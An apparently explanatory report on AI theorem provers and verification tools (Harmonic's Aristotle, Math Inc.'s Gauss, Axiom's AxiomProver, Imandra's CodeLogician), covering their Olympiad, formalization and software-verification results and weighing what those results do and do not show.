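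Yuclid is a C++ program designed for speed, and its results are less trustworthy than those of a small kernel that many people have examined. But according to the technical report's reference list, Harmonic's public collection of Olympiad solutions has Lean proofs for all five problems that Aristotle solved, including the geometry problem.

### The conditions of the Olympiad result

Aristotle solved the first five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. A human with perfect scores on five problems received a gold medal that year. The other AI systems that reached gold-medal level also failed to solve the sixth.

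Harmonic's staff translated the six problem statements into Lean by hand, and Achim and colleagues emphasize that people did no other formalization. Translating by hand was a sensible precaution, because a proof of a mistranslated problem would have been worthless. The result is therefore evidence that Aristotle can prove a given statement, but not that it can translate one into Lean.

"Gold-medal-level" describes the number of problems Aristotle solved. It gives little information about efficiency, because Harmonic does not report how long Aristotle took or how much computing it used in total. Human contestants work for four and a half hours on each of two days. Harmonic does disclose that the model had more than 200 billion parameters, that many copies of the lemma process ran in parallel, and that it used repeated rounds of feedback and retraining.

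ByteDance's Seed-Prover also reached gold-medal level with formal proofs in 2025. It writes a whole proof and revises it until Lean accepts it, whereas Aristotle builds a proof step by step. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same level with proofs in English, which human judges graded. Harmonic objects that a complicated English proof can be almost as hard to check as to write. The sign error that forced the retraction of three OpenAI papers in October 2026 supports this objection. By the end of 2025, a beta version of Aristotle had also solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including one version of Problem 124.

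### What the VERINA test measured

VERINA is a benchmark from researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta for AI that writes verifiable code. As Harmonic used it, each of its 189 entries has a program, a condition on the input, a condition that the output should satisfy, and the claim that the program always satisfies it. Aristotle had to prove or refute each claim. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that it proved 160, refuted 23, and left six unsettled.

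Harmonic reports this result as 96.8%, the share of claims that Aristotle either proved or refuted. Shanker's (2025) forum announcement, *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, uses the same figure for "proof generation", although Aristotle proved only 84.7% of the claims. The higher figure is still fairer, because no system could have proved the 23 false claims. Aristotle proved 96.4% of the 166 claims it didn't refute.

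The benchmark's programs are supposed to meet their specifications, but Aristotle proved that 23 of them, about one in eight, do not. One of these programs picks the *k* most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample was the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with *k* = 2. Both 4 and 1 appear twice, so either order seems reasonable. A comment in the specification describes the order only as "decreasing frequency", but the formal condition also requires tied numbers to be in the order they first appear in the list, which the program doesn't guarantee.

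Harmonic lists this case as a proof that the algorithm "has a bug", but later says the specification is at fault because it doesn't capture the intended meaning. A refutation shows only that the program and the specification disagree. A person who knows what the program is for has to decide which one to change.

(The refutation ends with a Lean command, `native_decide`, that runs the program with Lean's compiler instead of evaluating it in the kernel. It therefore relies on the compiler as well as the three standard axioms. With a list of five numbers, anyone can check the result by hand.)

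The 160 proofs don't show that the other specifications are good. One proved program finds the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence, meaning the longest rising series of numbers that remains after some are deleted. Its specification requires that some increasing subsequence has the length the program returns and that none is longer. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned 0 would pass, because an empty subsequence counts as increasing. The inventory theorem also demanded too little. Refutations expose specifications that demand too much or contradict the program, but not those that demand too little, which only make the proof easier.

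VERINA can also test whether an AI writes good specifications, but Harmonic ran only the verification part. Harmonic's *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* lists "code generation that doesn't require human verification" as a use of the company's technology. The benchmark result doesn't support that, because somebody still has to read the specification. A job advertisement from Harmonic (2026) suggests the same, as it is for a formal verification engineer who will work with customers to define what they need verified.

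### Using Aristotle, and comparing it with rivals

Mathematicians and programmers can use Aristotle through a website, a Python library or the command line. Harmonic's *Aristotle SDK* gives one command that fills every `sorry` in a Lean project and another that translates a mathematics paper into Lean. The system now works as an agent and, according to Harmonic's *The AI agent that proves software correct*, can edit files directly in a customer's code repository.

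Aristotle doesn't always deliver a proof. Bbbbbbbbba (2026), a user of the Lean community's forum, posted a message in which Aristotle reported reaching its budget and suggested resubmitting the file with any partial progress. Another user in the same discussion waited a few hours and received the original theorem with the `sorry` still in place, which made it clear that the theorem hadn't been proved. Lean and Mathlib also change quickly, and Aristotle used one fixed version of each. Adfor (2025) posted an error caused by Aristotle failing to find a file that the user's code depended on. These reports date from November 2025 and January 2026, so the current version may behave better.

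Independent comparisons are scarce. Harmonic ran the Olympiad and VERINA tests itself, although anyone can check the published Olympiad proofs in Lean. lean-eval, a public leaderboard for hard formalization problems in Lean, checks every submission automatically. However, its organizer screened the problems with Aristotle and typically dropped any that Aristotle could solve with a single request. A low position there would therefore be weak evidence of how Aristotle compares with its rivals on ordinary work.

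### Extending the method to C and Verilog

On October 27, 2026, Harmonic extended Aristotle to C, which programmers use for much low-level software, and to Verilog, which engineers use to design chips. Harmonic charges by usage, and customers can run the system on their own computers.

Neither C nor Verilog has Lean's built-in connection between programs and proofs, so the code must first be translated into Lean. According to Harmonic's current product page, *Aristotle*, a conventional compiler does the translation without AI. For C, it uses separation logic, a method for reasoning about which parts of memory code can read or change. Engineers can write the required properties as assertions in the code, which the compiler also translates, or describe them in English for the AI to write as Lean theorems. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) reports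 that Aristotle also analyses the code and suggests properties itself.

The product page uses the example of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read a web server's memory by asking it to send back more data than they had sent. The requirement, written in English, is that the response is never longer than the request. A proof of this would rule out oversized responses, but the engineer would have to add a second property about the contents to rule out a response of an allowed length that contained somebody else's data.

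Aristotle reports each property as proved, refuted or unresolved. A proof lists its assumptions, and a refutation includes a counterexample that the customer can run on the original code.

| Part of the process | What produces it | What could reveal an error |
|---|---|---|
| Lean version of the code | A fixed compiler | A counterexample that fails when run on the original code |
| Property written as an assertion | An engineer, then the compiler | A person reading it |
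| Property described in English | AI | A person reading the Lean theorem |
| Proof | AI | Lean's kernel |

The first row has a gap because the compiler could mistranslate the code. Harmonic stresses that its compiler is deterministic, but this means only that the same code always gives the same translation, including any mistakes. If a mistake causes a false alarm, running the counterexample will reveal it, but a false proof has no counterexample to run. For C in particular, the compiler has to reproduce many awkward rules about memory and overflow, so it belongs in the trusted base just as much as Lean's kernel does.

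Harmonic promises on its product page to prove that C code has "no undefined behavior", meaning operations whose result the C standard leaves open, such as reading beyond the end of an array. EconoTimes describes the checks as covering functional correctness but only some forms of undefined behaviour, so customers have reason to ask which forms are included.

Harmonic's main software example is LibTomMath, the large-number library mentioned in the first section. The Russian trade-press report *ИИ научился математически доказывать, что код рабочий. Осталось убедить в этом компьютер* (Antipov, 2026) adds that Aristotle fixed three bugs in the library, which is used by the programming language Tcl and the remote-login program Dropbear SSH. Aristotle also made modular exponentiation, a basic operation in cryptography, 31–38% faster in Harmonic's own tests. This kind of code is well suited to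 verification because its specification is short and allows only one right answer for each input, and because a programmer who speeds it up by hand can easily introduce an error that rarely shows up.

At the chip company Tensordyne, Aristotle found hardware bugs that appeared only after 110,000 clock cycles. Ordinary simulation can easily miss bugs that take this long to appear. On Harmonic's site, a Tensordyne engineer also praises Aristotle for finding ambiguities in the company's written specifications, which may be as valuable as the proofs. Antipov points out that no independent comparison has confirmed these results.

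### The fusion exercise

DIII-D, a fusion research facility in San Diego run by General Atomics, said Aristotle rebuilt part of its reactor-control software in four hours, according to *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. EconoTimes' fuller account describes two separate pieces of work, based on the summary of a talk for a November workshop of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

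In one, Aristotle examined Verilog already in use in an instrument that measures the plasma with laser light. It found several rare errors, which the General Atomics researchers say could have taken days to find by hand. This work was not part of the four hours.

The other started with a research paper and a 254-word prompt. Aristotle wrote C code to calculate the attachment fraction, roughly a measure of how much the hot plasma is in contact with the reactor's exhaust surfaces. It then wrote a Verilog version for a reprogrammable chip, which can do the calculation faster, and proved on the first attempt that the two versions give bit-for-bit identical results. The four hours covered the C code, the Verilog and the proof. Harmonic's product page quotes Mitchell Clark of DIII-D as saying that Aristotle also verified the safety of the C code, but he doesn't list the properties it verified.

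Four hours is impressive for this, as writing the hardware version alone could take a specialist much longer. But Aristotle wrote both of the programs it proved equivalent. If it had misread a formula in the paper, the same mistake could be in the C and the Verilog, and the proof would still succeed. To rule that out, somebody would have to compare the C code with the paper, or with the version DIII-D already runs. Clark says Aristotle "reproduced" an algorithm from the facility's control system, which suggests that the researchers made some comparison, but the proof they report covers only the two new programs.

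## What have Axiom and Math Inc. achieved by formalizing mathematics?

Axiom and Math Inc. use AI to translate mathematics into Lean, sometimes thousands of pages at a time. Carina Hong dropped out of Stanford in 2025 to found Axiom, whose system is called AxiomProver. Math Inc., led by Jesse Han, started the same year and built an agent called Gauss.

Most of Axiom and Math Inc.'s best-known results are formalizations of existing proofs, though AxiomProver also finds new ones. A formalizer follows a written proof and usually confirms a result that mathematicians already believed. Formalizing can still require finding new proofs, because published proofs skip steps and occasionally contain mistakes, which the formalizer must fill in or fix before Lean will accept the proof.

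### How a large project runs

A project normally starts with a blueprint, a plan in ordinary mathematical language that breaks the theorem into definitions and small lemmas and records which depend on which. Lean lets a proof use a lemma whose own proof is still missing and marked `sorry`, so many people or agents can work on different lemmas at once. The theorem is fully proved when no `sorry` remains.

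Math Inc. worked this way on its first large project, the strong prime number theorem, in September 2025. The prime number theorem estimates how many primes are below a given number, and the strong version has a much smaller margin of error. People wrote the blueprint with some help from a language model, and Gauss worked mainly upwards from the lemmas that didn't depend on any others. When Gauss failed to prove a lemma, it returned an analysis of what had gone wrong. Poiroux (2025) says in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, a forum thread the company opened to answer questions, that failures usually happened because Gauss had mistranslated the lemma, the step was too big, or the English statement was wrong. A mathematician then corrected the blueprint or added intermediate steps.

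Lean can prove some mistranslated statements, so its check doesn't catch them. Jason Rute, another participant in the thread, gave the example of `1/2 < 1`. Unless told otherwise, Lean treats 1 and 2 as natural numbers and rounds 1/2 down to 0, so it accepts a proof that 0 is less than 1. The lemma is true but useless to a later step that needs the fraction. Poiroux replied that this kind of error had happened a few times, and that Gauss sometimes skipped the bad lemma later.

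The finished proof has about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions, according to Math Inc., and took three weeks. People overstated Gauss's advantage by comparing this with the 18 months that a human-led Lean project on the prime number theorem had taken. The human project, which Kontorovich organized with Terence Tao, began at the end of January 2024 and had proved the basic theorem by April 8. Many of its participants were learning Lean as they went. Gauss also adapted three of its seven main files from their code.

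### Packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions

The sphere-packing problem is to find how densely equal balls can fill a space. In eight dimensions, the best arrangement centres them on the points of a pattern called the E8 lattice and fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Maryna Viazovska proved this in 2016 and later received a Fields Medal. Cohn and Elkies had shown in 2003 that any function meeting certain conditions gives an upper limit on the density of every packing. Viazovska found a "magic" function whose limit equals the density of the E8 packing, so no packing can be denser.

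Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, started to formalize the proof in early 2024, and several other mathematicians joined them. According to *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), they had written about 20,000 lines of Lean before Gauss took over. This code defined packings, density, the E8 lattice and the magic function, stated the main theorem, and developed much of the theory behind it. They also had a detailed blueprint, and Viazovska had written its first version. One large gap was a proof that the two halves of the magic function behave correctly under the Fourier transform. It required an integral along an awkward path that touches the edge of the region where the function is defined.

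Gauss filled this and every other gap in five days, bringing the code to 80,000 lines, which a clean-up cut to 60,000. In Hariharan (2026), *Discussion for Autoformalization*, a thread for questions about the result, Poiroux said the company had given Gauss no mathematical hints and had not changed the blueprint. Chris Birkbeck, a member of the human team, believed people had written all the key definitions. A coding agent counted 161 new definitions in Gauss's work, and the ones Birkbeck looked at were mostly trivial.

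The 24-dimensional case is better evidence of what Gauss could do without a plan. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* reports that Gauss received only the published paper and turned it into about 120,000 lines of code, although it could build on the eight-dimensional code. The work took two weeks, according to Math Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*. The code for both dimensions reached 500,000 lines before Gauss condensed it to about 200,000 for release.

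### The dispute over the eight-dimensional proof

The human team had wanted AI companies to take part. It accepted proofs from Harmonic's Aristotle and tried to organize a test in which each company would give the team direct access to its model. The team postponed the test because only one company was willing and able to provide access.

Math Inc. had approached the sphere packing team in autumn 2025 with proofs from Gauss that filled 30 gaps, including an integral the team had been stuck on for months. It contributed some of these proofs and then went quiet. According to the team's account in the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, Han emailed Hariharan on January 29, 2026, to suggest a coffee. The next morning Han asked for help with 24 dimensions. Hariharan suggested finishing eight dimensions first, and Han replied that Gauss had already done so.

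The team had planned to make part of the work a student's thesis. Jeremy Avigad, who is Hariharan's doctoral supervisor and so not a neutral observer, called what happened "drive-by proving", a phrase he took from a colleague. Credit was one concern, since most of the team were early in their careers. But Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, worried more that the company would declare the project finished. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so he considered the bare formalization "close to worthless". The team wanted to understand the argument better and build a library for later work, and few people would volunteer to rewrite a proof that others thought was finished.

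Poiroux told Scientific American that Math Inc. was too small to both improve Gauss and work on the project, so it concentrated on Gauss. It then tried the eight-dimensional proof as a test and was surprised when Gauss completed it. Poiroux admitted that the company hadn't fully considered the consequences, and he understood why the silence looked deliberate. Math Inc. let the team inspect the code before any announcement. The team confirmed that Gauss hadn't changed their definitions or added axioms, and looked for tricks that might fool Lean. The two sides then announced the result together, and Math Inc. promised to help tidy and maintain the code.

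Poiroux's explanation accounts for the months of silence, but not for why Math Inc. didn't ask before running Gauss on somebody else's project. Math Inc. also says it had set itself the goal of completing the project, which sounds less accidental than a test that happened to succeed.

The team did try to use the code, but Hariharan and colleagues found that cleaning up the proof was harder than generating it. Gauss's code was repetitive, with some proofs hundreds of lines long and even a proof that 4 = 2 + 2. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that by October the team had thrown the code away and was writing its own, still with a lot of help from AI. They say Math Inc. "tried to hijack" the project and contributed nothing to mathematics beyond an impressive demonstration. That seems harsh on the 24-dimensional proof, since no human team was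 waiting to write a better one, but it's hard to dispute for the eight-dimensional proof, because the team tried to use that code and gave up.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom's largest formalization is of a theorem for which checking was much more valuable. A group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine to give another and each has an inverse, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists every finite simple group: the cyclic groups of prime size, the alternating groups, 16 families called groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

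The original proof is roughly 15,000 pages long, spread over more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. It also has a history of gaps. Samoilova (2026), in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*, dates its supposed completion to 1983, but the last part, which is 1,221 pages long, did not appear until 2004. Before Axiom's project, formalizers had covered only parts of the proof. In 2012, Georges Gonthier and colleagues produced a computer-checked proof of one part, the theorem that every group with an odd number of elements is "solvable", and *odd-order* provided the first Lean version in July 2026.

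Axiom announced its formalization of the whole classification of finite simple groups in late October. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, or about 1.8 million lines a day. Mathlib, with more than 600 contributors since 2017, had about 2 million lines in total at the start of the year. The agents began with a blueprint of 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books. The totals on the project's site, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), are now 715 works and 2.05 million separate declarations.

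The agents found many errors in the published proof. Most were small, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but 34 were serious enough for Axiom to call them noteworthy. Some published statements had counterexamples. The worst problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains the theorem, which concerns involutions, transformations that undo themselves when repeated. The centralizer of an involution *t* is the set of elements in the group that commute with *t*, meaning that applying them before or after *t* gives the same result. Much of the classification works by studying these centralizers. For any group *G*, O(*G*) denotes its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A group breaks into smaller pieces along its normal subgroups.) *G* is unbalanced if it has an involution with centralizer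 *C* such that O(*C*) doesn't lie inside O(*G*).

For example, the rearrangements of seven cards that use an even number of swaps form a group. This group is simple, meaning it can't be broken into smaller groups, and its O(*G*) contains only the rearrangement that leaves every card in place. Let *t* swap cards 1 and 2, and cards 3 and 4. Any rearrangement that commutes with *t* must keep cards 5, 6 and 7 in the last three places, though it may reorder them. The three rotations of those cards therefore form a normal subgroup of the centralizer. This subgroup has an odd number of elements and isn't inside O(*G*), so the group is unbalanced.

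The theorem describes which groups can be unbalanced, and it is used in the classification to show that no simple group is missing from the list. Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion that the theorem's 1986 proof depends on. Axiom proved the theorem in a different way, so the classification still holds. Group theorists who knew the original proof took part in the work, which also produced a new result in group theory.

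The best argument for the two companies' work is that Axiom found a false step that had been in the first-generation proof for 40 years. It found the step because Lean rejected it when the agents tried to formalize the proof. Axiom is also publishing its list of errors, so the literature can be corrected.

A weak point of the finished theorem is that its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully, and considers Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof rules out definitions that leave an actual simple group off the list, because the theorem would then be false, but it doesn't rule out definitions that make the list too broad.

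### New theorems

Researchers looking for a new proof give AxiomProver a problem in English. It translates the problem into Lean and looks for a proof, which a separate program checks. Mathematicians then write an ordinary article to go with the proof. When Axios published *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, five journals had accepted papers of this kind, eight more papers were out as preprints, and six were in preparation. Ken Ono, a number theorist and Axiom's founding mathematician, told Axios that AxiomProver had sometimes produced a complete proof of an open problem on its own in about 24 hours.

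When a journal accepts a paper, a referee has judged the result new and worth reading, which Lean can't do. But people chose the problems and wrote the articles, so acceptance is better evidence of what mathematicians can do with AxiomProver than of what it can do alone.

Axiom's most striking new result, a proof of extended versions of the Riemann hypothesis, came at the end of November, nine days after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the original hypothesis made with Claude. The original concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, and the extended versions make the same claim about similar functions belonging to other number systems. Axiom proved the claim for two large classes of these systems, called totally real fields and CM fields. Adding √2 to the rational numbers gives an example of the first class, and adding √−1 gives an example of the second.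 Hong said the proof combined the company's earlier work on these functions with the method used for the original hypothesis. Axiom also found a new way to prove the generalized Ramanujan–Petersson conjecture, for which Pierre Deligne's work in the 1970s had already supplied a proof.

The Lean proof of the extended hypotheses takes three published theorems as axioms, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Claude攻克黎曼猜想9天后，中国00后女生创办的AI公司再获新突破* (2026). Lean has therefore checked that the result follows from those three theorems, but has not checked the theorems themselves. Mathematicians routinely rely on published theorems, and these three are probably correct, but Axiom had shown only a month earlier that a published proof can be wrong for decades. Axiom has promised a version without the extra axioms.

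### Can anyone use 16 million lines?

Axiom's next big project tried to address Avigad's complaint that nobody could build on the sphere packing result. The Stacks Project is an online reference on algebraic geometry, about 7,500 pages long, which Johan de Jong started in 2005 and hundreds of mathematicians have extended. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, published on November 4, 2026, announced a translation of the whole work in some 16 million lines. A modern proof in the field can depend on a long chain of earlier theorems. Until those were in Lean, formalizing a new result could mean formalizing much of the subject first.

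Every result in the Stacks Project has a permanent four-character tag, which Axiom attached to the matching Lean code so that readers can compare the two. Axiom's `StacksCore` holds code that a person has compared with the original and brought up to Mathlib's standards, while `StacksFrontier` holds AI-written code that has not yet had that review. Outsiders can claim a piece of `StacksFrontier`, review it and move it to `StacksCore`. Contributors include Hariharan and Bhavik Mehta, both from the sphere-packing team. Mehta was also a core contributor to the classification.

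This is a sensible arrangement, but the review could take a very long time. A person reviewing 1,000 lines every working day would need more than 60 years to get through 16 million. Reviewers can skip most of the proofs, since Lean has checked those, and concentrate on definitions and statements. But for the code to meet Mathlib's standards, they also have to check whether each result is general enough and whether it duplicates another. Gauss had trouble with both in the sphere-packing project, where Birkbeck found that it had defined a concept that Mathlib already had in a more general form.

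Even running the code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he recounts on Xena. The classification is more than three times as long as that proof.

Formalized proofs also need upkeep, because Lean and Mathlib change constantly and old code stops working unless somebody repairs it. Kim Morrison, one of Avigad's co-authors, said in 2025 that AI formalizers would have to do such repairs before they could really take part in the Lean community. Gauss has since made some progress, moving the sphere-packing project to a newer version of Lean when asked. Poiroux then combined Gauss's code with the team's latest changes by hand, and accepted blame for doing it badly.

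Mathematicians disagree about whether to go ahead anyway. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, argues that the technology is ready and supports a call by Math Inc.'s Jared Duker Lichtman for a project to formalize all known mathematics. Avigad and colleagues share the goal but think a bad formalization is worse than none, because it uses money and discourages anyone from doing the job properly. Alonso (2026), reviewing their essay in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, says they would prefer to discard deficient AI code and redo it with AI's help.

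Faster formalization strengthens the case for starting again. Armstrong (2026) reports in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that he and his collaborators formalized a major theorem about fluid flow in roughly 48 hours and 414,000 lines, and a 145-page paper of his own in about 36 hours. If mathematicians can regenerate a proof in two days, they have little reason to keep an ugly one. Good definitions are harder to replace because every later proof depends on them. The Stacks library could therefore be more valuable than the classification, if people review it.

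The discarded code may also be useful as training data. Provers such as Aristotle learn from proofs that Lean has accepted, and a clumsy proof is still a correct example. However, a model trained on many clumsy proofs might learn to write proofs the same way.

### Does skill in mathematics carry over to software?

Harmonic's founders argue that a system that can reason through mathematics should also be able to reason through engineering, and Axiom describes the Stacks library as a software-engineering challenge as much as a mathematical one. This view has some merit, because the same kernel checks theorems about programs and theorems about groups. Agents that can divide a project of millions of lines, keep its parts compatible and repair what breaks should also be useful on large programs.

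Software is in one way an easier market than mathematics. Avigad called the sphere-packing formalization nearly worthless because everybody already believed the theorem, but nobody should be that confident in new code. A customer who wants to know whether a program can leak a password doesn't care if the proof is repetitive or includes an unnecessary step such as 4 = 2 + 2.

But the agents that formalized the classification and the Stacks Project had books and papers to follow, which supplied the definitions, the statements and, apart from the errors, the arguments. A program rarely comes with any of these. Somebody has to say what it should do and define in Lean what each instruction means. The prover then has to discover facts that the programmer never wrote down. For example, to prove that a loop correctly adds up a list of payments, the prover needs to know that after each step the running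 total equals the sum of the payments so far. That fact is easy to guess, but the corresponding facts for a database serving thousands of users at once can be very hard to find. Verifying programs is closer to AxiomProver's work on open problems than to translating a textbook, so the huge formalizations are weaker evidence that the agents can do it than their size suggests.

Programs also change much more often than theorems. The classification will be the same in ten years, but a company may alter its payment system every week, and each change can break the proof. Gauss's upgrade to a newer version of Lean is only a small test of that kind of repair, because the theorem stayed the same, while in software the specification may change along with the code.

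## How does Imandra analyse trading systems and program code?

US regulators require stock-trading venues to describe how they handle orders, so these venues, unlike most programs, have at least a partial written account of what they should do. Denis Ignatovich and Grant Passmore founded Imandra in 2014, under the name Aesthetic Integration, to prove that a venue's rules work as its operator has described them to regulators and clients. According to *Financial Industry Looks to Automated Reasoning* (Basar, 2015), Ignatovich had been head of central risk trading at Deutsche Bank in London, and Passmore, his former college roommate, was a mathematician who specialized in formal verification. The company has since extended the method to ordinary program code.

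### The UBS dark pool

A dark pool is a private venue that matches buyers and sellers without displaying their orders to the market. In January 2015, UBS agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about $14 million to settle a case over its dark pool. UBS had told the regulator that it accepted only orders priced in whole cents, as the rules require for shares worth a dollar or more. The SEC (2015) found that for almost three years UBS had accepted hundreds of millions of orders priced in fractions of a cent. When the best public bid was $50.00, a client could bid $50.002 and go ahead of everyone at $50.00. At least one order type allowed this, and UBS had pitched it almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency traders. UBS had also failed to tell some clients about a feature that kept some orders from trading with such firms. It neither admitted nor denied the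 findings.

Later that year, in *Case Study*, Ignatovich and Passmore (2015) turned UBS's then-current public description of its rules into about 800 lines of code and wrote four requirements for their software to check. Two came from the SEC case: no order in the book may have a fractional-cent price, and only the restrictions UBS had disclosed may stop two compatible orders from trading. They expressed the second by requiring that any two possible situations with the same best orders and the same disclosed restrictions either both lead to a trade or both don't. If a hidden factor could block a trade, some pair of situations would violate this requirement.

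The most interesting result concerned the ranking of orders. Imandra found three orders at the same effective price that UBS's description could not put in a consistent sequence:

- Order 1, an ordinary order, ranks above Order 2, a "conditional indication" that its sender must confirm before it trades. They arrived at the same time, and ordinary orders then have priority.
- Order 2 ranks above Order 3, which is also a conditional indication, because Order 2 is larger.
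- Order 3 ranks above Order 1 because it arrived earlier.

The remaining requirement was that the better-priced of two otherwise equal orders should trade first. It failed because UBS let clients choose a setting that holds back certain orders. The requirement itself was arguably wrong here, since it made no exception for clients who had chosen the setting.

The analysis won the company first place in a competition run by UBS, ahead of more than 600 others. The University of Edinburgh's *Grant Passmore, LFCS alumnus and AI innovator, goes from strength to strength* describes the ranking problem as a fundamental flaw that the bank and the SEC had both missed. That slightly overstates the finding, because Ignatovich and Passmore hadn't consulted UBS and knew nothing about its actual software. The rule about size also comes from a sentence on who is first to receive an invitation to confirm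 a trade. If UBS used the rule only for invitations, as it may have, its description of the venue was ambiguous but the venue could still rank orders consistently.

Proving things about UBS's filing probably wouldn't have exposed the original misconduct either. UBS promised in the filing to reject fractional-cent prices, so a faithful model of it would have passed the test while the real venue broke the rule. (A model of UBS's user manual would have failed, because the manual used $50.002 as an example.) To check the venue's actual conduct, Ignatovich and Passmore also proposed that Imandra generate tests for the live system from the model, and replay the venue's past orders through the model to find any that the venue had handled differently.

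### Proofs and counterexamples

The current version of the engine, ImandraX, works on models in the Imandra Modeling Language (IML), which is based on the programming language OCaml. An IML model is a program that can run, but its functions have no side effects, so the engine can also treat them as mathematical definitions. ImandraX can search for a counterexample to a property among runs of limited length, or try to prove by induction that the property holds for runs of any length.

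*Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that adds up payments between firms, so that each firm pays or receives a single net amount. These net amounts should sum to zero. They do when there are no payments, and each new payment subtracts an amount from one firm and adds it to another, so the total stays the same. By induction, the total is zero for any number of payments. This holds in exact arithmetic, but the original program used Python's floating-point numbers, which round, so its total could drift away from zero. The researchers fixed this by switching to decimal numbers.

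A counterexample is most useful when it shows two sensible rules interfering. Imandra wrote an extended version of the London Stock Exchange's rules, under which an order due to expire during an auction must stay until the auction ends. The program postpones the expiry to one tick after the auction's scheduled end. But another rule postpones the end of the auction if certain orders remain unfilled, and that delay can also be one tick. ImandraX found a case where both rules apply and the expiry falls on the same tick as the end of the auction. The program handles expiries first, so the order misses the auction. A tester could easily check each rule separately and never try this combination.

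### Region decomposition

Region decomposition divides all possible inputs to a program into groups, called regions, and gives the condition for entering each region, the result there, and a sample input. It helps with questions that don't have a yes-or-no answer. For example, a compliance officer may want to see every way a venue can charge a fee.

Suppose a venue charges 0.1% for orders above 1,000 shares from preferred clients, 0.2% for other orders above 1,000, and 0.3% for the rest. This gives three regions:

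| Condition | Fee | Sample order |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 shares, preferred client | 0.1% | 1,001 shares, preferred |
| More than 1,000 shares, any other client | 0.2% | 1,001 shares, not preferred |
| 1,000 shares or fewer, any client | 0.3% | 500 shares, preferred |

Every order belongs to exactly one row. The table also shows that a preferred client who orders exactly 1,000 shares pays the highest rate, which the venue may not have intended. For a complicated program, the user can restrict the analysis, for example to preferred clients, or tell ImandraX not to look inside a particular function.

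The number of regions depends partly on how the program is structured, because ImandraX follows the branches in the code. If the code checked the client's status before the size of the order, it would charge the same fees but have four regions, since small orders from preferred clients and from other clients would take different branches.

Lin and colleagues applied the method to the London Stock Exchange's price list and found six regions in the calculation of the execution fee. At the standard rate of 0.45 basis points (0.0045%), a £1,000 trade would cost 4.5p, but a minimum charge of 11p applies to trades below £2,444.44. They state that the client pays 11 basis points, 24 times the advertised rate, but 11p on £1,000 is 1.1 basis points, about 2.4 times the rate. The threshold is correct, and the error is in the English explanation, which the prover doesn't check.

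### CodeLogician

Few programmers know IML, so in March 2025 the company launched CodeLogician, which uses a language model to translate source code into IML, starting with Python (Imandra, 2025). The model rewrites loops as recursive functions and turns anything that changes while the program runs into an explicit input and output. If the code calls an outside library, the model can declare a function whose behaviour is unknown. Users can add assumptions about that function, but any proof that uses them is valid only if they are true.

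ImandraX rejects a translation that has inconsistent types or missing definitions, or that might never finish running. The language model then retries the translation or requests help from a person. Once ImandraX accepts the translation, the model helps write properties for the engine to check and explains the results.

CodeLogician also tracks which files depend on which, so after a change it retranslates only the affected ones. This helps with the upkeep problem that makes software harder to verify than mathematics. A newer product, Imandra Grounds, records which claims still hold as the code changes, but it is only in private preview.

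### The 41 to 47 point gain

To test CodeLogician, Lin and colleagues wrote 50 Python programs modelled on types of real system, such as an options market maker and a nuclear reactor's safety controls. They asked three questions about each program, such as how many distinct scenarios it allows or whether a safety property can fail. Five language models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered by reading the code. Four other language models then graded the answers from 0 to 1 on seven measures.

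The five models averaged between 0.53 and 0.60 when marked against CodeLogician's own answers, so CodeLogician scored perfectly by definition. Lin and colleagues conclude that CodeLogician closes a gap of 41 to 47 percentage points, and Imandra advertises this as an improvement in accuracy. But the experiment measured how far the other models' answers were from CodeLogician's, using programs, questions and a marking scheme that Imandra designed.

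The marking scheme penalises counting errors especially heavily. If a model's count differs from the key by *d*, its score is 1/(1 + log₂(*d* + 1)). One question asked how many "distinct routing scenarios" a transport program had for sea freight under geopolitical tensions, and the key was 117. GPT-5.2 answered 3, counting the levels of geopolitical risk, which is a defensible reading of a vague question. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60. By the formula, 3 scores 0.13, 60 scores 0.15, and even 116 would score only 0.5. The average on this measure was 0.19, compared with 0.64 for reaching the right conclusion and 0.75 for understanding the order of a program's decisions.

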